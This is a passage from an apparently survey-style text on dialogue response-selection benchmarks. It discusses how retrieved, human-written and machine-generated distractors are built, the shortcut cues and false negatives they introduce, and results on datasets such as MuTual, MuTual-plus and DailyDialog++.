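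Five crowd workers rated each line from 1 (clearly not an appropriate reply) to 5 (clearly appropriate), or 0 if it was ungrammatical. The researchers removed a line if at least three workers gave it 3 or more, or if at least three gave it 0. Workers rated the true responses in the same way, and the researchers dropped an item if three or more workers gave its true response 3 or less. This left 1,019 items with one right answer and three distractors each. When a subtitle line was removed because it was an acceptable reply and enough distractors remained, the researchers sometimes built a second item with that line as the right answer.

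In one item, a tourist asks a stranger to take a picture, the stranger asks which button to press, and the tourist points it out. The true response is "Do I have to focus it?" The distractors are "Could he not focus on that?", "But I do have ninja focus" and "Do not lose your focus!" All four contain "focus", so that word doesn't help identify the true response. TF-IDF, which matches words, chose correctly in 46.1% of items, compared with 67.1% with random distractors. Guessing gives 25%, so the distractors found by search cut TF-IDF's advantage over guessing by about half.

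Rejecting the camera distractors still takes little attention to the conversation. Nobody has mentioned a "he", and "ninja focus" would fit few exchanges with a stranger. Searching with the true response may also create a new cue, because if every distractor resembles the true response, the true response will tend to be the candidate most like all the others. A model could then choose that candidate without reading the history.

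Sato and colleagues tried to identify the fault in 50 of their distractors and succeeded for 22. Nine had the wrong grammatical subject, eight were inconsistent with the history, four gave too little information and one had the wrong tense. Even a distractor that is inconsistent with the history may be easy to reject from the final turn alone. In one example, a caller who is asked when a break-in took place replies, "I thought that would happen last night."

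Agreement among the workers was higher than on Douban, with a kappa of 0.63 when the ratings are split into acceptable and unacceptable, but only 0.22 on the full six-point scale. The comparison slightly favors the newer set because the ratings include the true responses, which most people readily accept. The filter also keeps replies that two of the five workers found acceptable, so some distractors are borderline.

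### Ranking ten chatbots

The researchers then tested whether selection scores could predict which chatbots people prefer. They trained ten systems of different designs and sizes on subtitles. For the human ranking, five people rated each system's own replies to 56 of the histories. For the automatic ranking, each system chose the candidate it assigned the highest probability as a continuation, and the researchers ranked the systems by accuracy on all 1,019 items.

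Spearman's correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), measures how closely each automatic ranking of the systems matched the human ranking. Here d is the difference between a system's two ranks, and n is the number of systems. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Two halves of the human ratings had a correlation of 0.87. The word-overlap scores did poorly, with −0.36 for BLEU on single words and 0.35 for ROUGE-L. Response selection scored 0.48 with the checked distractors and 0.43 on average with random ones.

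The gain from checked distractors is unproven. The correlation of 0.48 has a p-value of 0.19, so unrelated rankings of ten systems would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in five. Its 95% interval runs roughly from −0.2 to 0.9, so a difference of 0.05 is almost no evidence of a gain.

Sato and colleagues drew 100 random sets of distractors for the same histories, true responses and chatbots, and the correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.06 to 0.67. Depending on the draw, a researcher could conclude that selection accuracy is almost unrelated to quality or that random distractors work better than checked ones. Accuracy near 50% on 1,019 items has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so systems of similar quality can easily change order in the ranking. Averaging each system's accuracy over many draws would remove the noise from the choice of distractors with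 little extra work. The study built only one checked set, so it is not known whether a second search would have given a steadier ranking.

### Closeness and false negatives

Distractors that resemble good replies are more likely to be acceptable replies themselves. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, had three annotators look for acceptable replies among 500 distractors of each of several kinds. The annotators found 5 among random distractors and 10 among those from a word search. With counts this small, the difference could be chance, but other checks point the same way. In *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues* (2022), a hand check of 270 pairs found that better search methods returned more distractors that were acceptable replies.

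The false-negative rate also depends on the kind of conversation. It was 2% for word-search distractors in Gupta and colleagues' everyday dialogues and about 17% on Taobao, presumably because the same few polite answers suit many customer questions.

Huang, Du and Wan (2022), in *CrossDial*, faced the problem with scripts of Chinese crosstalk, a comic stage dialogue between a lead and a supporting performer. Each item has the true next line and three distractors, which the researchers found by comparing sentence vectors in two ways:

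- A response-similar distractor is a line that resembles the true response, as in Sato and colleagues' set.
- A context-consistent distractor is the line that followed a similar history in another script.

The second kind is especially likely to be acceptable, since it was a good reply to nearly the same conversation. In one item, a performer asked whether his partner liked novels too, and the search returned a line about reading only classical literature, which answers the question.

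The researchers discarded any match with a similarity above 0.8. They then checked a random 2% of the remaining distractors and found that 5.28% were false negatives. At that rate, with three distractors per item, about 15% of items would contain at least one false negative. By the topic-matcher formula, with four candidates instead of ten, a model with perfect judgment would score about 92%. For the test set, eight annotators therefore read every distractor along with the six preceding turns and removed the acceptable ones.

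Checking that distractors are actually wrong does not remove surface cues. A network that saw only the candidates chose correctly in 35% of the supporting performer's items and 41% of the lead's, against 25% for guessing. Huang, Du and Wan took these low scores as a sign that shortcuts were not a notable problem, since their best models reached 76% and 85%. But those models were pretrained on large amounts of text, and the candidate-only network was not. A network of the same type that also saw the history scored only 40% and 51%, so most of its gain over chance could be had from the candidates alone.

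### Filtering without people

Labeling every distractor by hand is practical for a test set but not for a million training examples, so researchers have tried to filter distractors automatically. The simplest filter is a similarity ceiling like the one in CrossDial. *Challenging Instances are Worth Learning* (2021) has a model write several replies to a scrambled history and keeps the one with the highest perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. The assumption is that an unnatural reply is less likely to be a good one.

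Feng, Tao and colleagues kept all the distractors but gave less weight to those that looked like good replies. They trained two models side by side, and a distractor that one model scored s counted with weight 1 − s in the other's training. On the Taobao test with human labels, this raised the P@1 of one network from 0.621 to 0.651.

Tightening any of these filters with a lower ceiling, a higher perplexity or a smaller weight removes some of the hardest fair distractors along with some false negatives, because both are among the distractors that look most like good replies. People can tell the two apart, though the kappas above suggest that they often disagree about borderline cases.

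Strict filtering by hand and by model is still current practice, and it can remove most of the draft items. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark that puts distracting material inside the conversation instead of in a list of replies, kept 209 of 1,340. The right answer to each item was fixed before any distractors were added, and items were discarded for faults such as ambiguous answers or weak distractors.

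Gupta and colleagues found the fewest false negatives, 2 in 500, among distractors that people had written to be wrong. A writer can keep a reply on topic while including a definite mistake, which a search engine cannot do.

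## Distractors written by people in MuTual

Annotators wrote every candidate in MuTual, including the true response. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2020) built the benchmark because models were scoring close to people on collections such as Ubuntu, while chatbots still gave replies that were illogical or defied common sense. They suspected that models could solve most items in the older benchmarks by matching words and topics. Each of MuTual's 8,860 items has four candidates, all of them on topic.

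### From exam question to test item

MuTual is based on English listening exams for Chinese high school students, who hear a conversation, read a question about it and choose one of three answers. The researchers collected 11,323 questions on 6,371 conversations from public websites. The conversations were sound recordings and the answer keys were images, so software converted both to text and people corrected the result. Because a chatbot has to reply to a conversation rather than answer a question about it, annotators turned each question into a response selection item.

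1. The annotator cut the conversation at some point after the clue to the answer had appeared. The part before the cut became the history.
2. The annotator rewrote the right exam answer as something the next speaker could say. This was the true response.
3. The two wrong exam answers became two distractors in the same way.
4. The annotator wrote a third distractor that also started from the right exam answer but was wrong for another reason.

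The five annotators were graduate students of English who had passed China's highest-level test for English majors. Each practised on 170 items until the work was accurate enough, and could skip a conversation that did not suit the format. Two inspectors discarded any item if they doubted that its answer was correct or was the only correct one.

In one item, a man asks a woman whether she enjoyed her dinner. She says that everything was perfect and that "your restaurant" gave Johnny a place to play while she talked to her sisters. In the true response, the man thanks her for the compliment. In the distractors, he apologizes that she did not have a good time, says goodbye to his brother, or tells "honey" to hurry because they will be late for dinner. The last two get the relationship wrong, since he works at the restaurant and she is a customer. The exam question was presumably about who the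 speakers are. The apology fits their relationship but contradicts her praise, so it is the extra distractor from step 4.

A model could reject all three distractors in this item from the woman's final turn alone, because that turn contains both "your restaurant" and the praise. In another item, a waiter tells a customer that the area is non-smoking, the customer offers to move to the smoking area, and the waiter says there are no free tables there. In one distractor, the customer asks the waiter to stop somebody else from smoking. The final turn hardly rules that out, but the turn before it shows that the customer is the smoker.

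The researchers encouraged annotators to copy phrases from the conversation into the distractors, so that a model could not find the true response by counting shared words. This worked about as intended, since on average 9.98% of the words in a true response also occur in the history, compared with 10.63% for a distractor. A program that preferred the candidate with less overlap would gain almost nothing. However, this comparison covers only word overlap, not other cues that might distinguish the true response.

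### The first scores

Cui and colleagues used 80% of the items for training and 10% each for development and testing, and kept all items from one conversation in the same part. RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on more text, scores each candidate separately. RoBERTa-MC processes each candidate with the history, then compares the four results before choosing. The table gives R4@1 and R4@2 on the 886 test items, in percent.

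| Method | R4@1 | R4@2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| TF-IDF | 27.9 | 53.6 |
| SMN | 29.9 | 58.5 |
| BERT | 64.8 | 84.7 |
| RoBERTa | 71.3 | 89.2 |
| RoBERTa-MC | 68.6 | 88.7 |
| People (three language-processing experts) | 93.8 | 97.1 |

With 886 items, the standard error of a score near 70% is about 1.5 points, so the gap between the two RoBERTa models is little evidence that either is better. Some of the paper's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) figures cannot be right. It lists 0.604 for random guessing, although the expected value with four candidates is 0.52, and 0.743 for an LSTM whose R4@1 and R4@2 scores allow at most 0.55.

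SMN, the network that Wu and colleagues built for Douban, does well on Ubuntu but barely beats guessing on MuTual. Cui and colleagues concluded that text-matching models cannot reason. They may be right, but SMN's low score is weak evidence about what MuTual's items require, because SMN had to learn English from about 7,000 of them, whereas BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on a great deal of text.

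Three experts agreed with the answer key 93.8% of the time, so the distractors cannot often be as good as the true response. At most about 6% of the items can be too hard for the experts, whether for this reason or another.

### Answering without the conversation

Cui and colleagues then removed the conversation history and had the trained models choose from the four candidates alone. RoBERTa still chose the true response in 43.7% of items, and RoBERTa-MC in 47.7%. RoBERTa scored 46.3 points above chance (25%) with the history and 18.7 points above it without, so it kept about 40% of its gain over chance. RoBERTa-MC kept 22.7 of its 43.6 points, or about 52%.

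The researchers take the drop in scores as a sign of the dataset's quality and of how much each turn matters. But they also say the distractors seem sensible until one reads the conversation. If that were true of every item, and nothing else set the true response apart, both models would have scored about 25% without the conversation.

These figures probably underestimate how well a model can choose the right response from the candidates alone, because the researchers removed the history only at test time. A model trained without the history too might do better.

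Some of the 47.7% may be fair inference, like that of the models in Balepur and colleagues' experiment that guessed the hidden question. There is also a likely flaw in the construction. Steps 2 and 4 both start from the right exam answer, so two of the four candidates should have something in common that the other two lack. The items printed in the paper show this clearly:

- In the restaurant item, two candidates are what a restaurant worker might say to a customer, one is for a brother and one for a "honey".
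- In the smoking item, two candidates fit a restaurant, one mentions a hospital and one a bus.
- In an item about the time in New York, two candidates give 11 a.m., one 11 p.m. and one 5 p.m.
- In an item about a museum's painting, two candidates mention $2,000,000, one $2,000 and one $30.

The same is true of the sample item on the public page that distributes *MuTual*. Two of its four candidates are about a woman's performance in Manchester. In the other two, she is there to watch a concert or to see a friend. Someone who had never read the conversations could guess between the two matching candidates and be right half the time, which is close to what RoBERTa-MC scored.

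Cui and colleagues did not test for this cue, and a few printed items cannot show how common it is. It also cannot explain why the plain RoBERTa scored 43.7%, since that model never compares candidates. Something in the individual replies must have helped it. This may have been negation, since several printed distractors state the opposite of the right answer ("The restaurant is not crowded at all" where the true response calls it too popular). Whatever helped RoBERTa probably takes some knowledge of English to use, because SMN, trained on the same items, gained almost nothing from it.

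The pairing would also fit RoBERTa's errors with the full history. In 62% of them, it ranked the true response second, compared with the one third expected if the errors were random. A model would make this kind of error if it found the right pair and then chose the wrong member, but also if each item had one hard distractor, which step 4 was meant to add.

### Shuffled turns and longer conversations

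Shuffling the turns of the history lowered RoBERTa-MC's score by only 3.8%. In the distributed files each turn starts with a letter for a male or female speaker, so a shuffled history still shows who said what. Many items ask about a fact that does not depend on order, such as where the speakers are or what a ticket costs, so even a model that followed conversations well might lose little on them after shuffling. The result still means that a model gains little on MuTual by tracking the order of a conversation, which agrees with the Ubuntu experiment in which Zhang, Xu and Huang swapped turns during training.

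Longer histories did not make the items much harder. RoBERTa scored 73.1% on the 290 test items with two-turn histories and 71.2% on the 287 items with the longest ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On histories of intermediate length, its scores ranged from 63.5% to 80.4% with no clear trend, and the highest score came from only 51 items. RoBERTa-MC did better on the longest histories (75.0%) than on the shortest (68.1%).

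Cui and colleagues concluded that the difficulty comes from the reasoning rather than from complex histories. Longer histories may also add little difficulty because the annotators decided where each one ends. They could end it as soon as the clue had appeared, so the clue may often be near the end however long the conversation is. A third of the test items also have only two turns of history. A benchmark made this way can test whether a model understands a short exchange, but it is a weak test of whether the model can keep track of a long one.

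### When a generic reply is hard to reject

A second version of the dataset, MuTual-plus, replaces one randomly chosen candidate in each item with a generic response such as "Could you repeat that?" or "I'm really sorry, I didn't catch that." The true response remains the right answer unless it was the one replaced, which should happen in about a quarter of items. The generic response is then the right answer, because all the other candidates are wrong. According to Microsoft Research's *MuTual* page, the generic response is there because a chatbot that picks replies from a fixed collection will sometimes find nothing suitable and should then say so.

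The table gives R4@1 on the test set, in percent. Models in the third column were trained on items that included generic responses, and those in the fourth were trained on ordinary MuTual.

| Model | MuTual | MuTual-plus, trained with generic responses | MuTual-plus, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 71.3 | 62.6 | 55.8 |
| RoBERTa-MC | 68.6 | 64.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 39.2 | 22.6 | not reported |
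| People | 93.8 | 93.0 | |

People hardly noticed the change. The models did, and each for a different reason, which can be worked out from the scores.

If RoBERTa, trained without generic responses, never ranked one first, it would fail on the quarter of items where the generic response is right. On the rest it would do a little better than its 71.3% on ordinary MuTual, because it would have one distractor fewer to reject. In 17.9% of the ordinary items it ranked exactly one distractor above the true response, and the replacement has a one-in-three chance of removing that distractor. The expected score is therefore 0.75 × (71.3 + 17.9/3), or about 58%. RoBERTa got 55.8%, so it behaved almost as if it never ranked a generic response first.

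The same calculation gives about 56% for RoBERTa-MC, but it scored only 40.2%, so it must often have chosen the generic response when that was wrong. Choosing the generic response in about half of all items, whether or not it was right, would produce this score. One plausible cause is that MuTual teaches a model to reject replies that conflict with the conversation, and "Could you repeat that?" doesn't conflict with it.

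GPT-2, an early text generator, chose the candidate that gave the whole text the highest probability. It scored 22.6% on R4@1, which is below chance, and 61.1% on R4@2. A model that always picked the generic response would get about 25% and 61%, so GPT-2 evidently picked the generic response nearly every time. About a quarter of the conversations in its training data ended in one of a few stock sentences, which made each of those sentences far more probable than any one specific reply. The log-odds account of the Ubuntu results predicts this weakness in ranking replies by raw probability.

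How hard a generic response is to judge depends on how the benchmark uses it. Always rejecting generic responses works only if they are always wrong. In MuTual-plus, a model that did this could score at most about 75%, and one that always accepted them would score about 25%. To do better, a model has to check the best specific reply against the conversation and decide whether it is good enough, which it can't do just by ranking the replies against each other.

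Cui and colleagues suggested that comparing all the candidates helps with this decision, since RoBERTa-MC and the equivalent version of BERT did better than their separate-scoring counterparts after training with generic responses. The lead is 6.6 points for BERT but only 1.7 for RoBERTa, which is too small to rely on. Comparison may also let a model rule out the generic response without reading the conversation, because if two specific candidates form a matching pair, the true response is probably still on the list.

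### Scores since 2020

Models closed most of the gap with human performance within about two years. The best score was 87% soon after release, according to Microsoft Research. *IRRGN* (Deng, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reported 93.9%, the first score above the human 93.8%. The difference is one test item, so the two scores are effectively equal.

Better pretraining accounts for most of this. *Channel-aware Decoupling Network for Multi-turn Dialogue Comprehension* (2023) reports that plain ELECTRA, a model pretrained to spot words that another model had swapped into a text, scored 90.0% on the test set. Adding the paper's network for separating speakers and turns raised the score to 91.6%. Deng and colleagues' system has a component that compares the candidates before and after combining them with the history, and another that links related turns. On the development set, the full system scored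 93.1%, and its large pretrained model alone scored 90.4%.

Training details also affect scores. In *Do It Once*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) got 77.0% from their own run of the same RoBERTa that had scored 71.3% in 2020. They then put all four candidates into one text so the model could compare them word by word. This raised BERT from 64.1% to 70.2% and RoBERTa-large from 84.4% to 87.0%. They explain the gain by comparison with people, who weigh the options against each other in multiple-choice questions. A gain would also be expected if the options contained a matching pair. Neither they nor Deng and colleagues repeated the no-history test on their stronger models, so it is unclear how much of the progress since 2020 came from using the conversation.

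MuTual-plus has stayed difficult for longer than MuTual. Deng and colleagues' system scored 84.5% on it, compared with 93.0% for people. A model that never chooses the generic response can score at most 75%, so the system must have recognized at least some of the cases where all the specific replies were wrong. *Back to the Future* (2022) reports that plain ELECTRA scored 90.7% on MuTual's development items and 82.6% on those of MuTual-plus. Results from 2024 were no higher. *PathReasoner* (2024), which adds a network for logical rules to RoBERTa, scored 88.9% on MuTual and 81.5% on MuTual-plus.

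All of these models had trained on MuTual's own items. In June 2023, Qin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, tested chat models that had not. ChatGPT scored 76.2% and its predecessor GPT-3.5 75.2%, while the best specially trained model in their comparison scored 93.5%. The chat models may have reasoned less well, but the specially trained model could also have learned the annotators' habits from the 7,000 training items. The items can be solved without knowing those habits, as the human experts showed.

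There seem to be no published MuTual scores for the language models of 2025 and 2026. Much smaller models matched people in 2022, so a current one would probably come close, at least after training on the items. But skill at reasoning may not carry over fully to conversations. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) gave models the same tasks as plain questions and within a dialogue. On a task about directions, Qwen3 30B fell from 1.00 to 0.65 in dialogue, and Mistral Small fell from 0.99 to 0.48. These are fairly small models, and they had to write answers instead of choosing replies.

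A high score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because the items have been on the web since 2020. MuTual's creators keep the test answers private and grade predictions that researchers email to them, but the development answers are public. Qin and colleagues evidently used the development items, since the scores they list for older models match the development scores from 2020. A model that had memorized those items and their answers could choose correctly without using the conversation.

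The test items are safer, but not completely safe. Their conversations come from exams that were on public websites before MuTual existed, so a language model may have been trained on the exam question and its answer, although storing the answers as images made this less likely. A model that had memorized the right exam answer could reject the two distractors made from the wrong answers, and would need the conversation only to choose between the other two candidates.

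## Comparing random, retrieved and generated distractors in training

Because training sets are too large to label by hand, most models train on random distractors. To teach models more, some researchers have added training tasks about the order of turns or given less weight to items that word overlap alone can solve. Others have changed the distractors, which needs no change to the model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compared four easily produced kinds of distractor with distractors that people had labeled.

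### Choosing among a chatbot's own replies

Their data come from a chatbot that talked with real users of Amazon's voice assistant. For each user turn they collected several candidate replies, some from templates for topics such as films and music and some from versions of GPT-2. Annotators marked every reply that was relevant and did not contradict what the chatbot had said before. The unmarked replies serve as distractors, so they are mistakes from a real chatbot and were not designed to be easy or hard.

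The researchers used 1,501 dialogues for training and 142 for testing, and dropped test turns with no acceptable reply. About 1,400 test turns remain, each with roughly two acceptable replies among about five candidates, so a random guess would be right about 39% of the time. R@1 here is the same measure as P@1 on Douban.

They then trained BERT repeatedly, keeping one acceptable reply per turn and changing only the distractors between runs. The last row of the table shows results with the other acceptable replies added.

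| Training distractors | Number per turn | R@1 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random turns from other dialogues | 5 | 0.488 | 0.688 |
| Two random turns from the same dialogue, two from another | 4 | 0.506 | 0.698 |
| Acceptable reply with words masked and refilled | up to 10 | 0.532 | 0.712 |
| Retrieved replies similar to the acceptable one | 2.2 on average | 0.533 | 0.718 |
| Replies that people labeled wrong | about 10 | 0.628 | 0.762 |
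| The same, with all acceptable replies | about 10 | 0.659 | 0.796 |

Training on random distractors put the model only about ten points above guessing. A BERT model that had done very well on the Ubuntu corpus got 0.486 here without further training, so its ability to reject random Ubuntu turns helped little in choosing among a chatbot's drafts. Training on the three harder synthetic kinds added two to five points.

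Human-labeled distractors lead the best synthetic kind by 9.5 points when both sides have one acceptable reply per turn. The 13-point gain in the abstract compares 0.659 with 0.532, so it also includes the benefit of the extra acceptable replies. That three-point benefit is uncertain because the score without the extra replies, 0.628, is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.05.

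The labeled distractors have two advantages that the experiment cannot separate. People had confirmed that they were wrong, and they came from the same generators and answered the same turns as the test candidates. Quantity is a less likely explanation, because the study tried different numbers of each synthetic kind and reported the best result, and scores stopped rising or fell beyond a certain number. The researchers attribute this to false negatives (acceptable responses treated as wrong), but that is doubtful for random draws from other dialogues, since drawing more of them does not change the share that are acceptable.

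The retrieved distractors probably included many false negatives. The researchers chose replies whose sentence vectors had a similarity of between 0.8 and 0.95 to that of the acceptable reply, whereas CrossDial discarded everything above 0.8 as too risky. The two studies measured similarity with different models, so the thresholds are not strictly comparable.

When a user said that one of their pets was a dog, the model trained on retrieved distractors chose "cool! what kind of pet?" When a user had just named a favorite band, the model trained on random distractors chose a reply asking who their favorite artist was. Both replies are on topic, and random distractors test little besides topic. The researchers picked these errors to show the advantage of human labels, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

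### Wrong replies that share words with the history

Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, had people write the distractors that later methods imitate. Their dataset, DailyDialog++, extends a collection of everyday English conversations. For each of 11,429 histories, it has five acceptable replies and five "adversarial" ones, which are wrong but share words or ideas with the history.

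The writers used words from the history, or closely related words, in replies that did not fit. Two other people then removed or rewrote any reply that was acceptable or borderline, and one more made a final check. In one conversation, where a speaker boasts that push-ups are a piece of cake, the distractors include "Push up the window and look out for a minute" and "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?"

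A model can no longer find the right reply by looking for shared words, but it may have other cues. The adversarial replies average 13.8 words and the acceptable ones 10.1, so a program that always picked the shorter candidate would probably beat guessing. Many of the adversarial replies are also odd on their own. In a chat about washing dishes, one distractor is a remark that table fans are getting very cheap online.

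### Masking and refilling

Gupta and colleagues automated the writing with a method called mask-and-fill.

1. Take a sentence related to the history, which can be a true reply, a line of the history or a reply found by search. (Hedayatnia and colleagues used only acceptable replies.)
2. Blank out at least two stretches of it at random.
3. Fill the blanks with a version of GPT-2 that has learned to complete replies from their histories, but show it the history of some other dialogue.

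The filled-in words then suit the wrong conversation. For example, a speaker asked about a hotel stay now replies that they enjoyed themselves a lot "at the marriage". To avoid producing an acceptable reply by accident, the program cannot reuse the original words, and it divides the probability of their ten most closely related words by 100. It discards results that differ from the original by fewer than two content words. It also writes up to four versions and uses another language model to pick the most fluent. Annotators found three acceptable replies among 500 of these distractors, slightly fewer than among random ones.

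Mask-and-fill keeps much of the topic and wording of a real reply, so topic is a weaker cue, but it produces bad grammar. One distractor for a marriage proposal contains "I really want i hope i can get some practical experience". A model could learn to reject sentences like that without reading the history.

Gupta and colleagues' second method, keyword-guided generation, generates a new sentence. GPT-2 gets an unrelated history plus one to three keywords from the real history. For a question about how long it took to get a license, GPT-2 produced "We will bring our license and documents." This removes the patchwork grammar, but all the distractors are machine-written, unlike the true replies.

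Park, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Negative Samples by Manipulating Golden Responses for Unsupervised Learning*, chose which words to mask more carefully. They gave each word w of the true reply the score

log P(w | history, rest of the reply) − log P(w | rest of the reply)

and replaced the words that scored above 0.5, about 27% of them. This is the log-odds formula from the Ubuntu section applied to single words. It finds the words that depend most on the conversation, which are the ones a model trained on random distractors should rely on.

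The altered replies were not always inappropriate enough to serve as wrong candidates. Crowd workers rated the appropriateness of true replies at 4.65 out of 5 on average, random replies at 1.19 and altered replies at 2.51. One altered reply got 3.25 even though it ended "and brother, and father my me".

### Replying to a garbled history

A good dialogue model given the real history will mostly write acceptable replies, so *Challenging Instances are Worth Learning* first garbles the history in one of two ways.

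The first method swaps the final turn with an earlier one, so the model tends to answer something already dealt with. The second replaces the last two or three turns with random turns from another dialogue, which changes the subject. To keep some connection with the original dialogue, the program also forces a keyword from the real history into the reply. It inserts the keyword where it is most probable, deletes everything after it and has the model finish the sentence.

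The program then keeps the reply r with the highest perplexity given the real history c, computed as P(r|c)^(−1/K), where K is the number of words in the reply.

The researchers added one such distractor per history to the training data for the Taobao shopping corpus, which already had one random distractor per history. The table shows R10@1 for a plain BERT and for one first trained to predict masked words in the shop's chats.

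| Added to the training data | BERT | BERT with practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.610 | 0.725 |
| A second random distractor | 0.614 | 0.689 |
| A reply to the garbled history | 0.661 | 0.754 |
| The same, without the perplexity filter | 0.622 | 0.729 |
| A reply to the real history | 0.431 | 0.568 |

Training on false negatives (fluent, sensible replies labelled "wrong") made both models much worse than training on no extra data, as the last row shows.

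The perplexity filter may also create a cue, because it keeps the least natural reply and a model could learn to prefer whichever candidate reads better. This preference cannot explain the gain, since people wrote all the test candidates. Part of the gain might come from learning to reject candidates that share words with the history. Taobao's distractors are unchecked search results, so this could raise the score without better judgment. On Douban, where people labeled the candidates, P@1 rose from 0.454 to 0.459 for the plain BERT and from 0.463 to 0.504 for the other model. With 667 test dialogues, the first gain is noise and the second is probably real.

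### Prompting GPT-3

In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, a large language model, to imitate the writers of DailyDialog++. The prompt shows two histories from that dataset, each with its human-written distractors, followed by the new history and the instruction "Create five irrelevant responses containing keywords of the given dialogue context". Five distractors cost about $0.03, a tenth of the price of human-written ones. Small changes in the prompt affected the output. For example, GPT-3 wrote gloomy replies when the researchers replaced "irrelevant" with "negative".

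Without examples, GPT-3 often copied lines from the history or wrote acceptable replies, and a model trained on its output did worse on both test sets. Drawing the examples from a pool of only nine histories, instead of the full 9,259, barely changed the adversarial-test score (0.938 against 0.941) but lowered the random-test score from 0.877 to 0.843.

Annotators sorted samples of three kinds of distractor into hard, random-looking and acceptable. They called 52.2% of GPT-3's distractors hard, about the same as for the human-written ones (51.2%) and more than for mask-and-fill (41.0%). They judged 4.2% of GPT-3's distractors to be acceptable replies, and therefore false negatives, compared with 1.4% of the human-written ones and 2.4% of those from mask-and-fill. At 4.2%, about one in five sets of five distractors would contain an acceptable reply. Nearly half of even the human-written distractors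 looked random to the annotators.

GPT-3 writes fluently, so bad grammar is no longer much of a cue to which replies are wrong. However, the length of its distractors had a correlation of 0.34 with the length of the examples in the prompt, so it may have copied the example writers' tendency to make wrong replies too long. The method is still used with newer models. *DRE* (2025) used GPT-4 to write both the acceptable and the adversarial replies for two dialogue collections, so at least the wrong ones can't be identified by machine style alone.

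### Results on random and adversarial tests

Lee and colleagues compared the methods under the same conditions. Each training list had one acceptable reply, five random distractors and five distractors of the kind named in the table. Each test list had one acceptable reply and five distractors, either all random or all human-written adversarial ones. The scores are BERT's R6@1, the share of test lists in which it ranked the acceptable reply first, so random guessing would score 0.167.

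| Five training distractors | Random test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.865 | 0.674 |
| Retrieved, similar to the true reply | 0.881 | 0.672 |
| Retrieved, sharing words with the history | 0.845 | 0.857 |
| Keyword-guided | 0.864 | 0.842 |
| Mask-and-fill | 0.869 | 0.856 |
| GPT-3, prompted with examples | 0.867 | 0.937 |
| Human-written | 0.870 | 0.954 |

The choice of training distractors changed BERT's score by up to 28 points on the adversarial test but made almost no difference on the random test. The two best kinds were also the most similar to the adversarial test's distractors, because people wrote one kind under the same instructions and GPT-3 imitated their writing to produce the other. Some of the eight-point lead of GPT-3's distractors over mask-and-fill may therefore come from BERT learning the writers' habits.

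Other models' scores on the random test fell. With ELECTRA, GPT-3's distractors lowered the random-test score from 0.893 to 0.873. Gupta and colleagues tested a poly-encoder, a faster model that encodes the history and each candidate separately. Mask-and-fill raised its adversarial R6@1 from 0.684 to 0.758 but lowered its random R6@1 from 0.849 to 0.821. Human-written distractors gave an adversarial R6@1 of 0.847 and a random R6@1 of 0.831.

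### Carrying over from one kind to another

Sai and colleagues trained models on random distractors only, on adversarial ones only, and on both. The table shows the percentage of replies each model correctly classified as acceptable or wrong, where guessing gives 50. BERT+DNN is a small network trained on top of a frozen BERT, RUBER-Large is a recurrent network, and DEB is a BERT model first trained on 727 million Reddit exchanges.

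| Model | Training distractors | Random test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | Random | 74.7 | 60.1 |
| | Adversarial | 60.5 | 87.7 |
| | Both | 73.9 | 86.6 |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.4 | 68.9 |
| | Adversarial | 64.0 | 90.5 |
| | Both | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| DEB | Random | 88.3 | 66.8 |
| | Adversarial | 86.2 | 82.0 |
| | Both | 88.7 | 92.7 |

Models trained only on adversarial distractors should easily reject random ones if they have learned to judge whether a reply fits, but BERT+DNN and RUBER-Large scored low on them. A random distractor is a normal reply to some other history, so its wording doesn't mark it as wrong. A model would accept it if it had only learned to recognize the wording of adversarial replies, or to reject replies that share words with the history, and either shortcut would explain the low scores. DEB did better, presumably because its training on Reddit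 had already taught it to reject unrelated replies.

Adding 500 adversarial replies for 100 histories to DEB's training data raised the share of adversarial replies it rejected from 45.6% to 70.9%. Such a large gain from so little data suggests that adversarial replies share an easily learned feature, though DEB may also have had the skill already and needed only a few examples to use it.

Mixing the two kinds avoids most of the loss, and newer work mixes distractors of different difficulty. *HiNS* (2026) trains a model to find relevant messages in long conversations. Its easy distractors are messages from other conversations, its medium ones are messages on other topics from the same conversation, and its hard ones are messages on the same topic by the wrong speaker.

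Training on one kind of hard distractor can help with another when both share many words with the history. Lee and colleagues also tested models on PersonaChat, a collection of chats between people playing invented characters, with one line copied from the history among the ten candidates. R10@1 was 0.316 after training on random distractors and 0.684 after training on GPT-3's, which rarely copy a whole line. On PersonaChat's random test, training on GPT-3's distractors instead of random ones lowered R10@1 by four points. Training on word-search distractors gave 0.637 on the copied-line test, but this is weaker evidence of transfer because the search can return the history's own lines, and one of the samples that Lee and colleagues print is an exact copy.

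The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. Distractors similar to the true reply did not improve BERT on the adversarial test, but they worked as well as any synthetic kind on the real chatbot's replies. This may be because the chatbot's candidates all answer the same turn, so wrong ones tend to resemble the acceptable ones. Mask-and-fill beat random distractors by 18 points on human-written adversarial replies but by only four points on the chatbot's mistakes.

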